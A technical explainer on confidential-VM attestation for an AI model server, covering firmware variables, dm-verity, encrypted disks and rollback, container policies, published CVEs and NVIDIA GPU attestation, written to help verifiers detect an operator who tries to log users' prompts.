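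If the TDX module doesn't handle a CPUID request, the guest gets an exception and its kernel can decide whether to ask the host. Linux asks the host only about the range reserved for hypervisor information, and treats other unknown requests as unsupported. As on SEV-SNP, a verifier has to know which kernel the guest runs to know how it treats the host's answers.

### Firmware variables and Secure Boot

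UEFI firmware stores its settings in variables, including whether Secure Boot is on, which signing keys it accepts, which software it forbids and which boot option it tries first. A physical computer keeps these variables in a flash chip on the motherboard, but the host often stores a virtual machine's variables in a file.

If an SEV-SNP host supplies the firmware variable file separately from the firmware, the launch measurement doesn't cover it. The operator could add its own signing key to the file and then boot a kernel signed with that key. The firmware would be genuine, Secure Boot would be on and the signature check would succeed, but the kernel could still copy the user's prompts. If the guest's virtual TPM is trustworthy, the change appears in PCR 7. A verifier should therefore compare the keys with the expected ones, as well as check that Secure Boot is on.

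Another option is to put the initial variables inside the firmware image. The secure processor then hashes them with the rest of the 4 MiB image, so a different signing key changes the launch digest. The guest can keep later changes in private memory until it shuts down. However, each permanent change, such as a new entry in the list of forbidden software, needs a new firmware image and a new reference value, which is acceptable for a model server that always boots the same way.

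On TDX, a changed signing key alters RTMR[0] but not MRTD, so a verifier who checks only MRTD can miss the change. Such a verifier can also miss a malicious ACPI table.

Measured direct boot makes the Secure Boot settings less important, because the firmware accepts only a kernel whose hash is in the table. But UEFI variables can also cause the firmware to load extra drivers, which run before the kernel and with the firmware's full privileges. Firmware for this kind of service should ignore variables from the host, or refuse to load drivers that the launch measurement doesn't cover.

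If the host stores firmware variables between boots, it can also restore an old copy. Suppose the company forbids a vulnerable bootloader on Monday and the operator restores Sunday's file on Tuesday. A signature on the file wouldn't reveal the rollback, because Sunday's file was also genuine. The verifier can detect it by requiring that the events recorded in PCR 7 or RTMR[0] include the current list of forbidden software.

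## Binding the root filesystem and encrypted disks

A guest can boot the published firmware, kernel and initrd and still run a model server that the host has altered. The launch measurement covers the kernel's code for reading a disk, but not the disk's contents, which the host supplies. When the kernel reads a block of the root filesystem, the host can return any bytes, and an ordinary filesystem driver accepts them.

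A single hash can tie the root filesystem image to the launch measurement. Before deployment, whoever builds the image computes a tree of hashes over it, and the guest's kernel uses dm-verity to check each block it reads against that tree. Only the hash at the top, the root hash, needs protection. Wilke and Scopelliti put it on the measured command line, while WhatsApp's service keeps it in the measured initrd. In both cases the launch measurement depends on every byte of the image, although the secure processor never reads it.

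### A hash tree over an 8 GiB image

Suppose the guest's root filesystem is an 8 GiB image divided into 4 KiB blocks. The builder hashes each block with SHA-256 and packs the 32-byte hashes into 4 KiB hash blocks. Each hash block holds 128 hashes, as the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page shows. The builder then hashes the hash blocks in the same way until only one hash block is left.

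| Level | Number of blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2,097,152 | 8 GiB |
| Hashes of the data blocks | 16,384 | 64 MiB |
| Hashes of those hash blocks | 128 | 512 KiB |
| Top block | 1 | 4 KiB |

The root hash is the 32-byte hash of the top block. The three levels of hashes take up 16,513 blocks, about 64.5 MiB or 0.8 per cent of the image. They can be stored on the same untrusted disk as the data.

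For example, the hash of data block 1,000,000, counting from zero, is entry 64 in hash block 7,812. The hash of that block is entry 4 in block 61 of the next level, whose own hash is entry 61 in the top block. The first time the kernel reads the data block, it may have to hash four blocks to check the data against the root hash. Later reads nearby require less hashing because the kernel keeps verified hash blocks in memory.

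Now suppose the host changes one byte of that data block. It has four options:

1. It leaves the tree alone. The block no longer matches entry 64, and the read fails.
2. It also corrects entry 64. Hash block 7,812 then fails to match the level above.
3. It corrects all three hash blocks. The top block then fails to match the root hash.
4. It also replaces the root hash on the command line. Every check inside the guest succeeds, but the launch measurement changes.

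A few settings weaken this protection. With `ignore_corruption`, the kernel logs a mismatch but still passes on the altered data. With `check_at_most_once`, it checks each data block only on the first read. According to the documentation, the kernel then misses tampering that happens while the system is running. This is a serious weakness in a confidential VM because the host can alter a block between reads. If these settings come from the measured command line or initrd, the host can't turn them on without changing the measurement, but a verifier has to know to look for them.

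### Other ways to protect the image

The initrd could instead hash the whole image at boot and compare the result with a single expected value. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) reports SHA-256 speeds of about 1 GB/s in a confidential VM, so hashing 8 GiB would take roughly nine seconds. The guest would also have to keep the hashed copy in private memory, using 8 of its 64 GiB, because the host could alter the disk after the check. With dm-verity, the guest starts sooner and never hashes blocks it doesn't read. But dm-verity slows reads at runtime. The paper reports 2.53 GB/s with it and 6.56 GB/s without it.

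Running everything from the initrd is the easiest setup to verify, because measured direct boot already covers the initrd and the guest has no root disk to mount. This suits a small system, but with an 8 GiB initrd the firmware would have to fetch and hash the entire file on every boot, and the contents would occupy memory.

Dm-integrity, another Linux mechanism, lets the guest write to the disk and stores a separate tag for each sector instead of building one tree. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-integrity* page, the tag can be a plain checksum or an HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret key. The host can change a sector and recompute its checksum, so only the keyed version protects a confidential VM. The default journal writes all data twice, which halves write throughput.

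Dm-integrity can't replace dm-verity for identifying software. Its tags show that someone with the key wrote each sector, and in the running example that someone may be the operator. Dm-verity's root hash identifies one exact image, and it can be public.

### Writable files and disk keys

A dm-verity volume is read-only, but Linux needs to write to directories such as `/tmp` and `/var`. Wilke and Scopelliti's initrd copies these directories into tmpfs, an in-memory filesystem, and SEV-SNP protects them there until the guest shuts down. The host can read the image, so their tools also delete the SSH server's keys from it, and the guest generates new ones at boot. A model server that stores nothing about its users may not need any other writable storage.

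A service that has to keep data between restarts can use an encrypted disk, but the host must not be able to get the key. One solution is to release the key after attestation. In Wilke and Scopelliti's version, the guest pauses in the initrd on every boot until the owner has checked its report and sent the disk key, encrypted using a public key in REPORT_DATA.

Wilke and Scopelliti use this method to encrypt the root filesystem, which protects the owner's software and secrets from the host. It does much less for the user in the running example, who needs protection from the owner. The launch measurement identifies an initrd that will start whatever is on the disk, and the operator can change the disk's contents without changing the measurement. A malicious host could also prepare its own disk and send the guest the matching key, since the guest accepts anyone who sends a working key as its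 owner. It is safer to put the programs on a dm-verity volume and use the encrypted disk only for data.

The other solution is to seal the key, so that a TPM releases it only if certain registers hold expected values. openSUSE (2025) describes a setup in which the disk unlocks automatically unless somebody has changed the kernel, the initrd or the command line. Each software update changes the registers, so the distribution's tool predicts the new values and updates the TPM's policy. In a confidential VM, the TPM must be virtual and protected from tampering by the host, and its keys must survive a restart. As of 2025, Coconut SVSM's virtual TPM didn't keep its keys across restarts, so it couldn't unseal a disk key sealed during the previous boot.

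Sealing can also fail because the registers describe the boot software and may not identify the disk. If the host swaps in its own disk and the initrd accepts it, the registers still have their expected values, so a program on the false disk can request the real disk's key from the TPM. systemd can prevent this if it measures the key of each disk it opens and stores the result in PCR 15, provided that the sealing policy includes that register. This measurement is optional, and a Fedora ticket, *Full disk encryption bypass on systems using TPM*, reports that users can seal a key to PCR 15 without being warned that nothing is measured into it by default. Version 260 of systemd added a more direct check, in which the guest can hold a hash of the expected disk key and refuse any disk with a different key (pid_eins, 2026).

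The initrd's behavior after a failed unlock also matters. Pulse Security's *Mashing Enter to bypass full disk encryption with TPM* describes an ordinary machine where a failed unlock led to a root shell in the initrd. The tester could still use the TPM from that shell to open the disk. The host controls a confidential VM's virtual console, so the guest should halt instead of offering a shell.

### Old data on an encrypted disk

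Encryption hides data but doesn't prevent changes to it. Standard disk encryption produces a sector of the same size as the original, which leaves no room for a tag that would reveal changes (Brož, Patočka and Matyáš, 2018, *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption Extended Version*). If the host flips one bit of a disk encrypted with AES-XTS, the usual mode, 16 bytes decrypt to garbage and the kernel gets no error. The host can't choose what the garbage will be, but it can save a copy of an encrypted sector and put it back later, and the sector will decrypt to the old data.

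Adding tags stops the first attack but not the second, because Monday's sector comes with Monday's valid tag. Brož and colleagues, whose authenticated encryption has been in Linux since version 4.12, say that their design doesn't detect replayed data and that detection needs a trusted store separate from the disk. Authenticated encryption is also still experimental for the LUKS2 format, according to the *v2.8.0 ReleaseNotes* for cryptsetup, the standard Linux tool for managing encrypted disks.

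Sommer and colleagues measured the read speeds below in a confidential VM. The last column concerns an old copy that the host restores while the guest is off.

| Protection | Read speed | Altered block detected? | Old copy detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.56 GB/s | No | No |
| AES-XTS encryption | 4.10 GB/s | No | No |
| AES-XTS with SHA-256 tags | 4.11 GB/s | Yes | No |
| AEGIS-128 authenticated encryption | 5.07 GB/s | Yes | No |
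| dm-verity (read-only) | 2.53 GB/s | Yes | Yes, by its root hash |

In this test, adding SHA-256 tags to encryption did not slow the confidential VM's reads. In an ordinary VM, the tags reduced read throughput from 10.33 to 5.94 GB/s. The difference is probably because extra copying between private and shared memory already limits a confidential VM's reads.

Restoring an old copy of a disk is called a rollback attack. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on a running guest from attacks on one that is off. A running guest can detect an old block using integrity data kept in private memory. But the host can crash the guest, which clears that memory, and then restore an old copy of the whole disk. When the guest restarts, it can't distinguish the attack from an ordinary crash.

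Suppose a program allows ten guesses at a PIN and stores the count on disk. If the host restores the disk after each guess, the count never reaches ten. A replayed disk can also cause an operating system to load old, vulnerable programs, as *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (2025) describes.

A hash tree prevents rollback if its root is stored where the host can't change it, as *On Scalable Integrity Checking for Secure Cloud Disks* (2024) explains. The measured root hash of a read-only image meets this condition. An older image has a different root hash and therefore a different launch measurement, which a verifier who has withdrawn the old reference value will reject. But the root of a writable disk changes with every write, and a confidential VM has no storage of its own to keep the latest value while it is off.

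Designers therefore have to store something outside the machine. Sommer and colleagues' system saves a counter with an outside service that the guest trusts. Contacting the service for every write would be slow, so the system batches writes, and a crash can lose the last one or two batches. Chu and colleagues copy disk writes to other machines and restore lost data from them. This added at most 19 per cent overhead in most of their tests, although throughput fell by 71 per cent on a simulated mail server that constantly forces data to disk. Without such protection, a guest produces the same launch measurement whether its data disk is current or a month old.

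### Null ciphers in LUKS2 headers

In October 2025, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw in eight confidential computing systems that used LUKS2 disks. The company's *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) traces the flaw to the header at the start of the disk. The header holds the disk key, encrypted under a passphrase, and records which cipher encrypts the data. Nothing authenticates the header, so the host can rewrite it.

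LUKS2 also supports a null cipher, which returns data unchanged. A host could supply a disk whose header selected that cipher, and the guest would open it without an error and write its secrets to it in plain text. If the header also applied the null cipher to the stored disk key, any passphrase would open the disk, so the attacker would not need to know the real one. The guest's measurement would still be correct, because the measured code is genuine and trusts the header.

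In dstack, the container platform, the flaw could expose the keys to the guest's WireGuard encrypted network, according to *CVE-2025-59054 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The host could also put its own files on the disk in advance and perhaps influence what the guest ran. Trail of Bits knew of no real-world attacks.

Cryptsetup's developers replied that LUKS wasn't meant to provide integrity in this setting and that null ciphers were needed for compatibility. Cryptsetup 2.8.1 refuses a null cipher on the stored disk key unless the passphrase is empty. This is only a partial fix, because the header can still specify a null cipher for the data. An attacker who has seen a genuine header can keep its stored key unchanged and change only the data cipher.

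A complete fix has to start by copying the header into private memory, so that the host can't change it between the check and its use. Trail of Bits then gives three options:

- The guest computes a keyed hash over the whole header and rejects any change. Trail of Bits prefers this option, and Flashbots' tdx-init and Fortanix's Salmiac adopted it.
- The guest checks that each security setting in the header has an approved value. Edgeless Systems' Constellation, Oasis ROFL, dstack, Cosmian VM and Secret Network chose this.
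- The guest measures the header, without its random values, into a runtime register. A remote verifier or key server then decides which settings to accept.

The eighth system was Edgeless Systems' Contrast, which GitLab's *GHSA-f5p4-p5q5-jv3h* (2025) lists as fixed in version 1.12.1. The fix is in version 0.5.4 of dstack and, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-58356* (2025), version 2.24.0 of Constellation. Trail of Bits also advises verifiers to reject the measurements of older versions.

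### Checking a guest's disks

A verifer who wants to trace a model server's files back to the launch measurement has four things to establish:

1. The signed values cover the root hash. Measured direct boot takes care of this on SEV-SNP, but a TDX verifier usually has to check a runtime register too. A root hash stored only on the disk is worthless, because the host can replace it along with the image. Some kernels accept any root hash with a valid signature, in which case the verifier has to trust the key holder.
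2. The initrd enforces the root hash. Its startup script must pass the hash to dm-verity and halt if the setup fails, without falling back to an ordinary mount.
3. No unchecked code runs from other mounts. These may include data disks, directories shared with the host and storage for containers. Linux can forbid running programs directly from a mount, but that doesn't stop Python from reading a script there. Model weights often have a separate volume, which needs a root hash of its own.
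4. Somebody outside the company can find out what the image contains. The best evidence is a build that outsiders can repeat from public source and that gives the same root hash.

The fourth is often the hardest, because the same files can produce different images. File timestamps, the filesystem's random identifier and the order in which the builder writes files all change the data blocks. Dm-verity also mixes a salt into every hash, so two builders with identical images get different root hashes unless they use the same salt. The build instructions have to specify all of these.

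*Kettle* (2026), a design for attested software builds, shows one way to make this manageable. Its guest image contains only what every build job needs and excludes each job's inputs, so the developers can produce one reproducible image per release, with a measurement others can predict. A company could do the same for a model server by keeping customer settings and model files out of the root image, but it would then have to bind those files separately.

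If the company publishes the image but not a repeatable build, an outsider can still compute the root hash and read the scripts and configuration files. But they would have to analyse the compiled programs' machine code or trust the company's claim about which source code it came from.

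## Binding containers, policies and run-time configuration

The root filesystem of a confidential VM often contains an agent instead of the application. The agent is a program that starts containers after boot at the host's request. The host can therefore have it run a model server that copies prompts, even when every block of the filesystem matches the published root hash.

Operators build guests this way because one generic image is much easier to maintain than one image per service. If a company runs 20 services and each guest image needs eight reference values, as in the earlier example, a verifier would need 160 launch measurements for separate images, and each update to a service would replace eight of them. A generic image needs only eight launch measurements for all 20 services. A cloud provider can also build and publish the generic image, so customers supply only containers.

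The drawback is that the launch measurement no longer identifies the service. A model server, a version of it that logs prompts, and an online shop all produce the same value.

### How the host controls containers

Many of these systems build on Kubernetes, which schedules containers across a group of machines. Its smallest unit is the pod, a set of containers that share resources. Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs each pod in its own virtual machine (VM), and the Confidential Containers project combines Kata with confidential VMs. Host software starts the VM, then sends requests to the Kata agent inside it, for example to pull an image, mount a volume or run a command.

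*Confidential Container Groups* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2024) describes how a host could misuse such requests by starting the expected containers, waiting until they have passed attestation and received a secret, and then adding containers that let an attacker in. Requesting reports more often doesn't solve this, because the host can always add a container after the verifier has read the latest one. The verifier needs to know what the agent will allow later, as well as what it has started so far.

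*Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes* (Kulke, 2025) compares three solutions. Developers could restrict Kubernetes to predictable operations, but its interface is very large and keeps growing. The guest could record every request in a log for the verifier to replay, much as Linux IMA records files, but some platforms have no runtime registers, and Kubernetes inserts values that a verifier can't predict. Kata uses the third, a policy inside the guest that allows only the requests it lists.

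### Putting the policy's hash in the report

A container policy usually lists the permitted images, commands, environment variables and mounts. It also determines whether the host may run extra commands in a container, copy files into the guest or read a container's output. The following steps tie it to the attestation report:

1. The service's owner writes or generates the policy and attaches it to the pod's description.
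2. The host hashes the policy and puts the hash in the host-data field when it launches the guest.
3. The host passes the policy file to the guest.
4. Measured software in the guest hashes the file and compares the result with the signed field. If they differ, the guest stops.
5. The agent checks each of the host's requests against the policy.
6. The remote verifier compares the signed field with the hash of a policy that she, or someone she trusts, has examined.

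The host carries out steps 2 and 3, so it has several ways to cheat:

| What the host does | Host-data field | What exposes or stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a looser policy and its true hash | Unfamiliar value | The verifier's comparison |
| Puts the expected hash in the field but delivers a looser policy | Expected value | The check inside the guest |
| Boots a guest image that ignores the policy | Expected value | The launch measurement |

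The case in the last row can also happen by accident. According to Kata Containers' *How to use the Kata Agent Policy*, the agent supports policies only if whoever built the guest image enabled that option. The verifier therefore has to check both the host-data field and the launch measurement, and know that the measured guest enforces the policy.

Kata's agent also supports a request that replaces the policy while the guest is running. If the original policy allows this request, the host can install a looser policy, and the report will still contain the original's hash. Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo* changed the company's example policy to refuse the request.

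The reference value depends on the size of the field that holds the digest. SEV-SNP's HOST_DATA has 32 bytes, the length of a SHA-256 hash, and TDX's MRCONFIGID has 48, the length of a SHA-384 hash. Confidential Containers puts the policy in a configuration document called initdata. The *Initdata Specification* truncates a digest that is too long for the field and pads a short one with zeros. A SHA-384 digest therefore loses its last 16 bytes on SEV-SNP, and a SHA-256 digest gains 16 zero bytes on TDX. The 32 bytes left after truncation are still enough to prevent a host from finding another policy with the same value, but a verifier that expects all 48 bytes on SEV-SNP would reject a genuine guest.

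### Confidential Containers, Azure and Contrast

Besides the policy, initdata binds the addresses and certificates of key servers and settings for fetching images, according to Confidential Containers' *Init-Data*. Binding the key server's address and certificate prevents the host from sending the guest to its own server without detection. On platforms that rely on a virtual TPM, the guest extends PCR 8 with initdata's digest after launch. The project's attestation service checks the digest and adds initdata's contents to a signed token, so a key server can require particular settings before it releases a secret.

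Parma, a design by Johnson and colleagues, is the basis for confidential containers on Azure Container Instances. The untrusted host downloads the container image and presents each layer to the guest as a disk. The guest mounts a layer only if its dm-verity root hash is in the policy, and it combines layers only in the listed order. The guest encrypts the container's writable space with a temporary key that never leaves protected memory.

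Parma's policies can also take earlier actions into account, for example to stop the host from mounting a second device over the first. Kata's policies couldn't do this when Kulke spoke in 2025, so they couldn't require one container to start before another. In Johnson and colleagues' tests, Parma typically added less than one per cent to the overhead of SEV-SNP itself, and about one per cent with Nvidia's Triton, a program that serves machine-learning models.

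An Azure customer can have Microsoft's attestation service check the hardware report and issue a token. The sample token in Microsoft's *Attestation in Confidential containers on Azure Container Instances* includes the SHA-256 hash of the policy and a status, "azure-compliant-uvm", for the guest image. A user who accepts that status trusts Microsoft to decide which guest images are safe, but she still has to compare the policy hash herself because the status doesn't cover it. Microsoft also had a Kata-based preview on its Kubernetes service, but its *Confidential Containers overview* set March 2026 as the preview's end date and suggested Container Instances as one of the replacements.

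Contrast adds a central service called the Coordinator, as Edgeless Systems' *Policies* explains. The owner gives the Coordinator a manifest that lists the permitted initdata hashes. Each pod sends the Coordinator an attestation report and gets a certificate only if its initdata hash is on the list. A user can then verify the Coordinator and the manifest instead of every pod. However, the manifest contains only hashes, so someone still has to read the policies behind them.

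On SEV-SNP and TDX, the host-data field is fixed at launch, so a new policy normally needs a new guest. Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, a service for combining several organisations' data, keeps its specification in an outside governance service, where participants can change it by vote. Thijsman and colleagues argue that this gives no definite guarantee about later behaviour. Their own design locks the manifest to the virtual machine. A fixed policy is less convenient for the operator, but a user who has checked it knows that it will apply until the guest shuts down.

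### A policy for the model server

Suppose the company in the running example writes this policy for its model server, shown in simplified notation:

    create a container only if
        image   = registry.example/model-server@sha256:9c1f...
        command = python server.py
        env     = MODEL_DIR=/models
        mounts  = /models (read-only, root hash 5be2...)
    allow requests to start and stop that container
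    refuse all other requests

The operator then builds a version of the model server that logs every prompt. The new image has a different digest, so the agent refuses to start it. If the operator edits the policy to allow the new digest, the policy's hash changes and the user's verifier rejects the report.

A slightly looser policy can let the operator log prompts without changing the hash. For example, it might name the image by a tag, such as `model-server:v3`, instead of its digest. The image's publisher can move a tag to a different image, and Chainguard's *OPA Gatekeeper* warns that even very specific tags on Chainguard's own images change often. The operator can move `v3` to the version that logs prompts, and the agent will start it because the name still matches.

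Generated policies avoid this problem. Contrast's tool looks up the digest when it generates the policy, and the guest pulls the image only if the digest matches. If someone later moves the tag, the deployment fails instead of running different code. Microsoft similarly advises against the tag `latest` because the policy contains measurements of the image's layers.

Owners can also relax a policy by using a wildcard for environment variables. This can be legitimate, because Kubernetes adds variables that owners can't predict, and Kulke gives `SERVICE_*` as an example of an acceptable pattern. But suppose the policy allows every variable that begins with `SERVER_`, and the model server records prompts when `SERVER_DEBUG=1`. The operator can then turn on recording without changing the approved code or the policy. A wildcard that accepts any name is worse, because it allows `LD_PRELOAD`, which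 makes Linux load a chosen library into a program as it starts. Auditors also found a flaw involving environment variables in WhatsApp's service.

The policy could also check the `/models` mount but allow additional mounts. The host could then mount its own directory over the one that contains `server.py`. The image digest and the command would still be correct, but Python would run the host's file.

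| Change | Policy hash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logging image, original policy | Same | The agent refuses the image |
| Logging image, policy edited to allow its digest | Different | The verifier rejects the report |
| Extra space in the policy | Different | The verifier rejects the report, although the rules are the same |
| Logging image under the old tag, in a policy that names the tag | Same | The operator's image runs unnoticed |
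| `SERVER_DEBUG=1`, in a policy that allows `SERVER_*` | Same | The server records prompts unnoticed |
| Extra mount, in a policy with no rule against it | Same | The host's file runs unnoticed |

The launch measurement is identical in all six cases. The user can find the last three problems only by reading the policy before she accepts its hash.

A policy can look strict and still have all of these gaps except the tag. Confidential Containers' documentation presents as restrictive an example policy that specifies an nginx web server image by digest. The policy's rule for creating a container succeeds if any one storage entry in the request has the approved image as its source. The rule doesn't check the command, the environment variables or the other mounts, so the host could change all of them. The example seems meant to illustrate the policy language, and the documentation recommends generating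 policies for real workloads.

### Policies that allowed too much

Vendors' default policies have also been a problem. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns customers not to use its "default permissive" policy in production. At a minimum, they must disable requests to run extra commands, because a cluster administrator could otherwise open a shell in a confidential container and read its data. The guest's memory would still be encrypted, and the guest could still produce a valid report.

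Generated policies have had flaws too. NVD's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026) describes an oversight in Kata's rule for copying files into a guest. In versions 3.4.0 to 3.28.0, it allowed a malicious host to overwrite programs inside containers and extract data. According to CVELogic's *Kata Container has CopyFile Policy Subversion via Symlinks*, the generated rule checked only the destination path, although other fields in the request could also affect where the data ended up.

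Contrast's generated policies had the same flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-rh99-wc69-c255* (2026) describes the effect as a "full guest takeover", and Corgea's *Contras Affected by CopyFile Policy Subversion via Symlinks* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version. Kulke had warned the year before that policy authors must closely follow changes to Kata's interface, because Kata also serves ordinary containers and its new features can inadvertently enable new attacks.

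In August 2026, Huber announced that Kata's policy generator didn't check mounts and storage strictly enough (*CVE-2026-77176*). A malicious host could mount content over sensitive locations or supply arbitrary content. Huber expected the fix in version 4.1.0.

Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-phhq-63jg-fp7r* describes an earlier flaw in Contrast that let the host put arbitrary data in some container directories. It arose because an image can declare that a directory is meant for a separate volume, but the specification leaves open what the directory should contain if the user doesn't supply a volume. The flaw affected only Contrast on physical machines, and only images that declared such a directory without a Kubernetes mount at the same path.

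A flaw in generated rules is awkward to fix because each existing policy contains a copy of those rules. Updating the generator doesn't change deployed policies, so owners have to generate new ones. Each new policy has a new hash, and verifiers have to stop accepting the old hashes, as they would old launch measurements.

A strict policy also doesn't protect users from a compromised container that the customer has listed in it, as Johnson and colleagues point out about Parma.

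### Secrets and settings that arrive after attestation

The host can read policies and initdata, so neither is suitable for passwords or keys. Edgeless Systems adds that anyone with permission to view a pod can read its policy, including values that came from Kubernetes secrets through environment variables. Services therefore usually fetch secrets after attestation. CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers CoCo infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) describes sealed secrets, which let the pod's description contain only references to the real secrets.

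In their Triton test, Johnson and colleagues released a data key encrypted with a public key tied to the guest's report, much as Wilke and Scopelliti release a disk key. In this design, an attestation service checks the report and issues a token, and a key server compares the token with its release rules. A helper container used the data key to open an encrypted volume containing the model, and Triton served the model without modification.

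This procedure keeps the secret from the host, but the user learns nothing about a setting that arrives the same way. The operator's key server could send the model server `log_prompts=false` on Monday and `log_prompts=true` on Tuesday, and the launch measurement and host-data field would be the same on both days. If the measured code has no prompt-logging feature, the setting does nothing. A reviewer should therefore check everything the code allows settings sent after launch to change, and assume the operator will choose the worst values.

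The service's owner can limit the risk in several ways:

- Put settings that aren't secret in the policy or initdata. Changing one then requires a new guest and a new reference value.
- Put the hash of the expected value in initdata, and have measured code check the value when it arrives. This works for a long random key, but the host could guess a short password by hashing likely candidates.
- Put a public key in initdata and accept only signed settings, which helps the user only if the operator doesn't hold the signing key.
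- Extend a runtime register with the setting before using it. A user who attested the guest earlier won't learn about the change until she requests another report.

Contrast's policies fix the environment variables that the owner defines in Kubernetes, but they don't check the integrity of settings that a pod mounts as files. If the owner moves a non-secret setting from a mounted file to an environment variable, the host can no longer alter its value.

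### Treating unmeasured input as hostile

Some input always stays outside the measurement and the policy. Guest software has to assume that an attacker chose it, even if it normally comes from the operator's own configuration system. Corgea's text of the Contrast advisory likewise says that content from the host remains untrustworthy after the fix.

For the model server, this means accepting only settings whose worst permitted value does no harm. It could accept between 1 and 64 worker threads, because a bad choice would only slow the service down, which the host can do anyway. It should refuse a log destination, plug-in name or shell command from the same source, since any of these could send prompts elsewhere or run new code. It should also copy the input into private memory before checking it, and refuse to start if it finds an unrecognised field.

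An initdata document specifies its own hash algorithm, so the guest has to read that field before it can verify the document. A bug in the code that reads these unverified bytes could let the host take over the guest before the check runs. This code should be small and accept only the few algorithms that the format permits.

Missing input can be as dangerous as false input. Edgeless Systems states that under Contrast's policies the host can omit an expected environment variable or a whole container. If the model server removes prompts from its logs only when `REDACT_LOGS=1`, the host can disable this protection by omitting the variable, so the safe design is to redact by default. If a separate container is supposed to block outgoing connections, the model server should reject prompts until it has confirmed that the container is running.

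## Reading a GPU's attestation report

An approved model server runs most of its computation on a GPU, which is in effect a second computer with its own processors, firmware and memory. Neither the SEV-SNP nor the TDX launch measurement covers any of these. If the operator in the running example attached a GPU whose memory the host could read, every CPU-side check could succeed and the prompts would still be exposed.

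NVIDIA's GPUs have a confidential mode in which the GPU blocks the host from its memory and signs its own attestation report. The mode first appeared in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on the later Blackwell and Rubin platforms. It normally works with a confidential VM. According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), this arrangement needs a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, preferably SEV-SNP.

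### Firmware, fuses and configuration

The most detailed independent account of the report comes from Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, who examined an H100. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the driver version and the version of the video BIOS (VBIOS), the firmware stored on the graphics card. A verifier uses them as follows:

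1. It checks the report's signature, and that the report contains the random number (nonce) the verifier has just sent.
2. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions.
3. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files for those versions. An IETF wiki page shows that NVIDIA's public service has separate entries for GPU drivers, GPU VBIOS and the switches that connect GPUs.
4. It compares each record with the permitted values.
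5. If everything matches, software in the guest can set the GPU to its READY state so that applications can use it.

The verifier picks the reference files by the versions in the report, so an old VBIOS with a known flaw can match its own reference file. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls the host can flash the VBIOS, so the verifier also needs a list of acceptable versions.

The word "driver" in these files is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that attestation still passed after they modified the NVIDIA driver in the guest's Linux kernel. The reply explained that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses (permanent settings burned into the chip) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. The operator could therefore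 install a driver that leaks the keys protecting the GPU's traffic, and the GPU's report would look normal. Only the CPU-side evidence can reveal the change, for instance through a dm-verity root hash that covers the driver.

NVIDIA's verification software turns the report into a list of claims. These are the main ones in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, with what a cautious verifier would require:

| Claim | Requirement |
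|---|---|
| Measurements match the reference values | Success |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | On the verifier's own list |
| Nonce matches | True |
| Secure boot | Enabled |
| Debug facilities | Disabled |
| Hardware model and device identifier | An expected model, and a different identifier for each GPU |

The debug claim matters because confidential mode normally disables tools that could leak protected memory. To trace individual commands for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) had to enable a GPU debug mode.

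The list has no separate claim for confidential mode. Meta treats a successful check as evidence that the mode is on, which is plausible because the records cover configuration. But NVIDIA's reference files give the records generic numbered names, so an outsider can't easily tell which record would change if the mode were off. Guest software can also query the driver, and should refuse to send any data if the mode is off. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes a reference design for Kubernetes that labels machines with the mode on. Those labels help with scheduling, but a remote user shouldn't count them as evidence, since the cluster's operator controls them.

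A mismatch can have a harmless cause. When a channel of the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is faulty, diagnostic software can disable it permanently by burning a fuse. According to an NVIDIA advisory, this changes the measurements, and attestation then fails with drivers older than r550.127.05. Replacing the model stored in HBM, however, doesn't change the GPU's report.

### Weights, CUDA kernels and prompts

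The GPU takes its measurements as it starts. It loads the VBIOS from the card, and the guest's driver then supplies the remaining firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and that hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. The firmware measurements therefore stay accurate while the GPU runs, whereas a launch measurement of guest memory becomes outdated once programs overwrite that memory.

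Everything specific to the AI service arrives afterwards, and none of it enters the 64 records. This includes the model's weights, the users' prompts, and the CUDA kernels, which are the programs that do the model's arithmetic on the GPU. It also includes the KV cache, which the GPU builds up during inference to store attention state for the text processed so far.

The weights take this route from the guest to the GPU:

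1. The model server reads a weight file into the guest's private memory.
2. NVIDIA's CUDA software in the guest encrypts the data with a key that the driver and the GPU agreed on at startup.
3. The software puts the encrypted data in a buffer that the host can also reach, because the GPU can't read the guest's private memory.
4. The GPU copies the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its protected memory.

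Prompts and CUDA kernels reach the GPU in much the same way. Encryption stops the host from reading or replacing them in transit, but the GPU accepts whatever the guest sends. If the guest sends altered weights, the GPU receives them as sent and its measurements stay the same.

Gu and colleagues had to infer part of this route because much of NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed source. Asad and Grunseid later added direct evidence from a Blackwell B200. While 8.25 GiB of data moved from the GPU to the guest, they recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, so the guest was decrypting essentially all of the transferred data.

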